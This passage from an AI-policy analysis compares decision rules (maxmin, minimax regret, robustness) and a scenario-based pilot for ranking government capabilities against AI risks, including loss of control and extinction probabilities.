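They tried a different method in a small pilot. They collected scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks. To make the scenarios as different as possible, they varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then judged which government capabilities would help in each scenario and ranked the capabilities under five rules. For example, one rule favored capabilities that help without causing serious harm to others, and another considered only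 the scenarios that threatened human existence.

Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. If the agreement among the other rules held up, a government could begin preparing before it had settled on a probability or an attitude to risk. But the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they give the ranking little weight. They also compared ways of responding to a crisis, not whether to restrict AI development, which people disagree about far more.

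Their method still requires someone to choose the scenarios. They gave every scenario equal weight to avoid predicting which was most likely, but they acknowledge that the makeup of the set then becomes an "implicit weighting". They note that 12 of 15 scenarios the United States used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. When several scenarios could fill the same place in their own set, they picked a more severe one.

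The three-policy example, in which the effects of each policy are known, shows how much the choice of probabilities to test can matter. A planner who tests the policies at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% finds restriction best in one case out of four. A planner who tests them at each whole percentage from 1% to 10% finds it best in eight cases out of ten. Neither has said that any probability is more likely than another, but if both choose the policy that is best most often, only the second will restrict AI.

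A government using a rule that depends only on the ends of the probability range has to decide where the range ends, even if it distrusts the available forecasts. Under the maxmin rule, it would choose restriction if the top of the range is above 2.25%. Under minimax regret, it would do so if the top is above about 4.7%. If the top is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both rules lead to doing nothing. If the top is 3%, the AI experts' median, the maxmin rule leads to restriction and minimax regret leads to resilience.

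Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a robust policy does not depend on these limits if it is better than the alternatives in every realistic scenario. But deciding which scenarios are realistic is also a judgment about likelihood, though much cruder than a probability. Officials can regard an uncontrollable superintelligence as a realistic threat without choosing between 0.38% and 3%, and regarding it as realistic is enough to justify cheap measures with other benefits. To decide whether a restriction that costs 10 units and halves the risk is worthwhile, they need to judge whether the probability of extinction is above roughly 2%.
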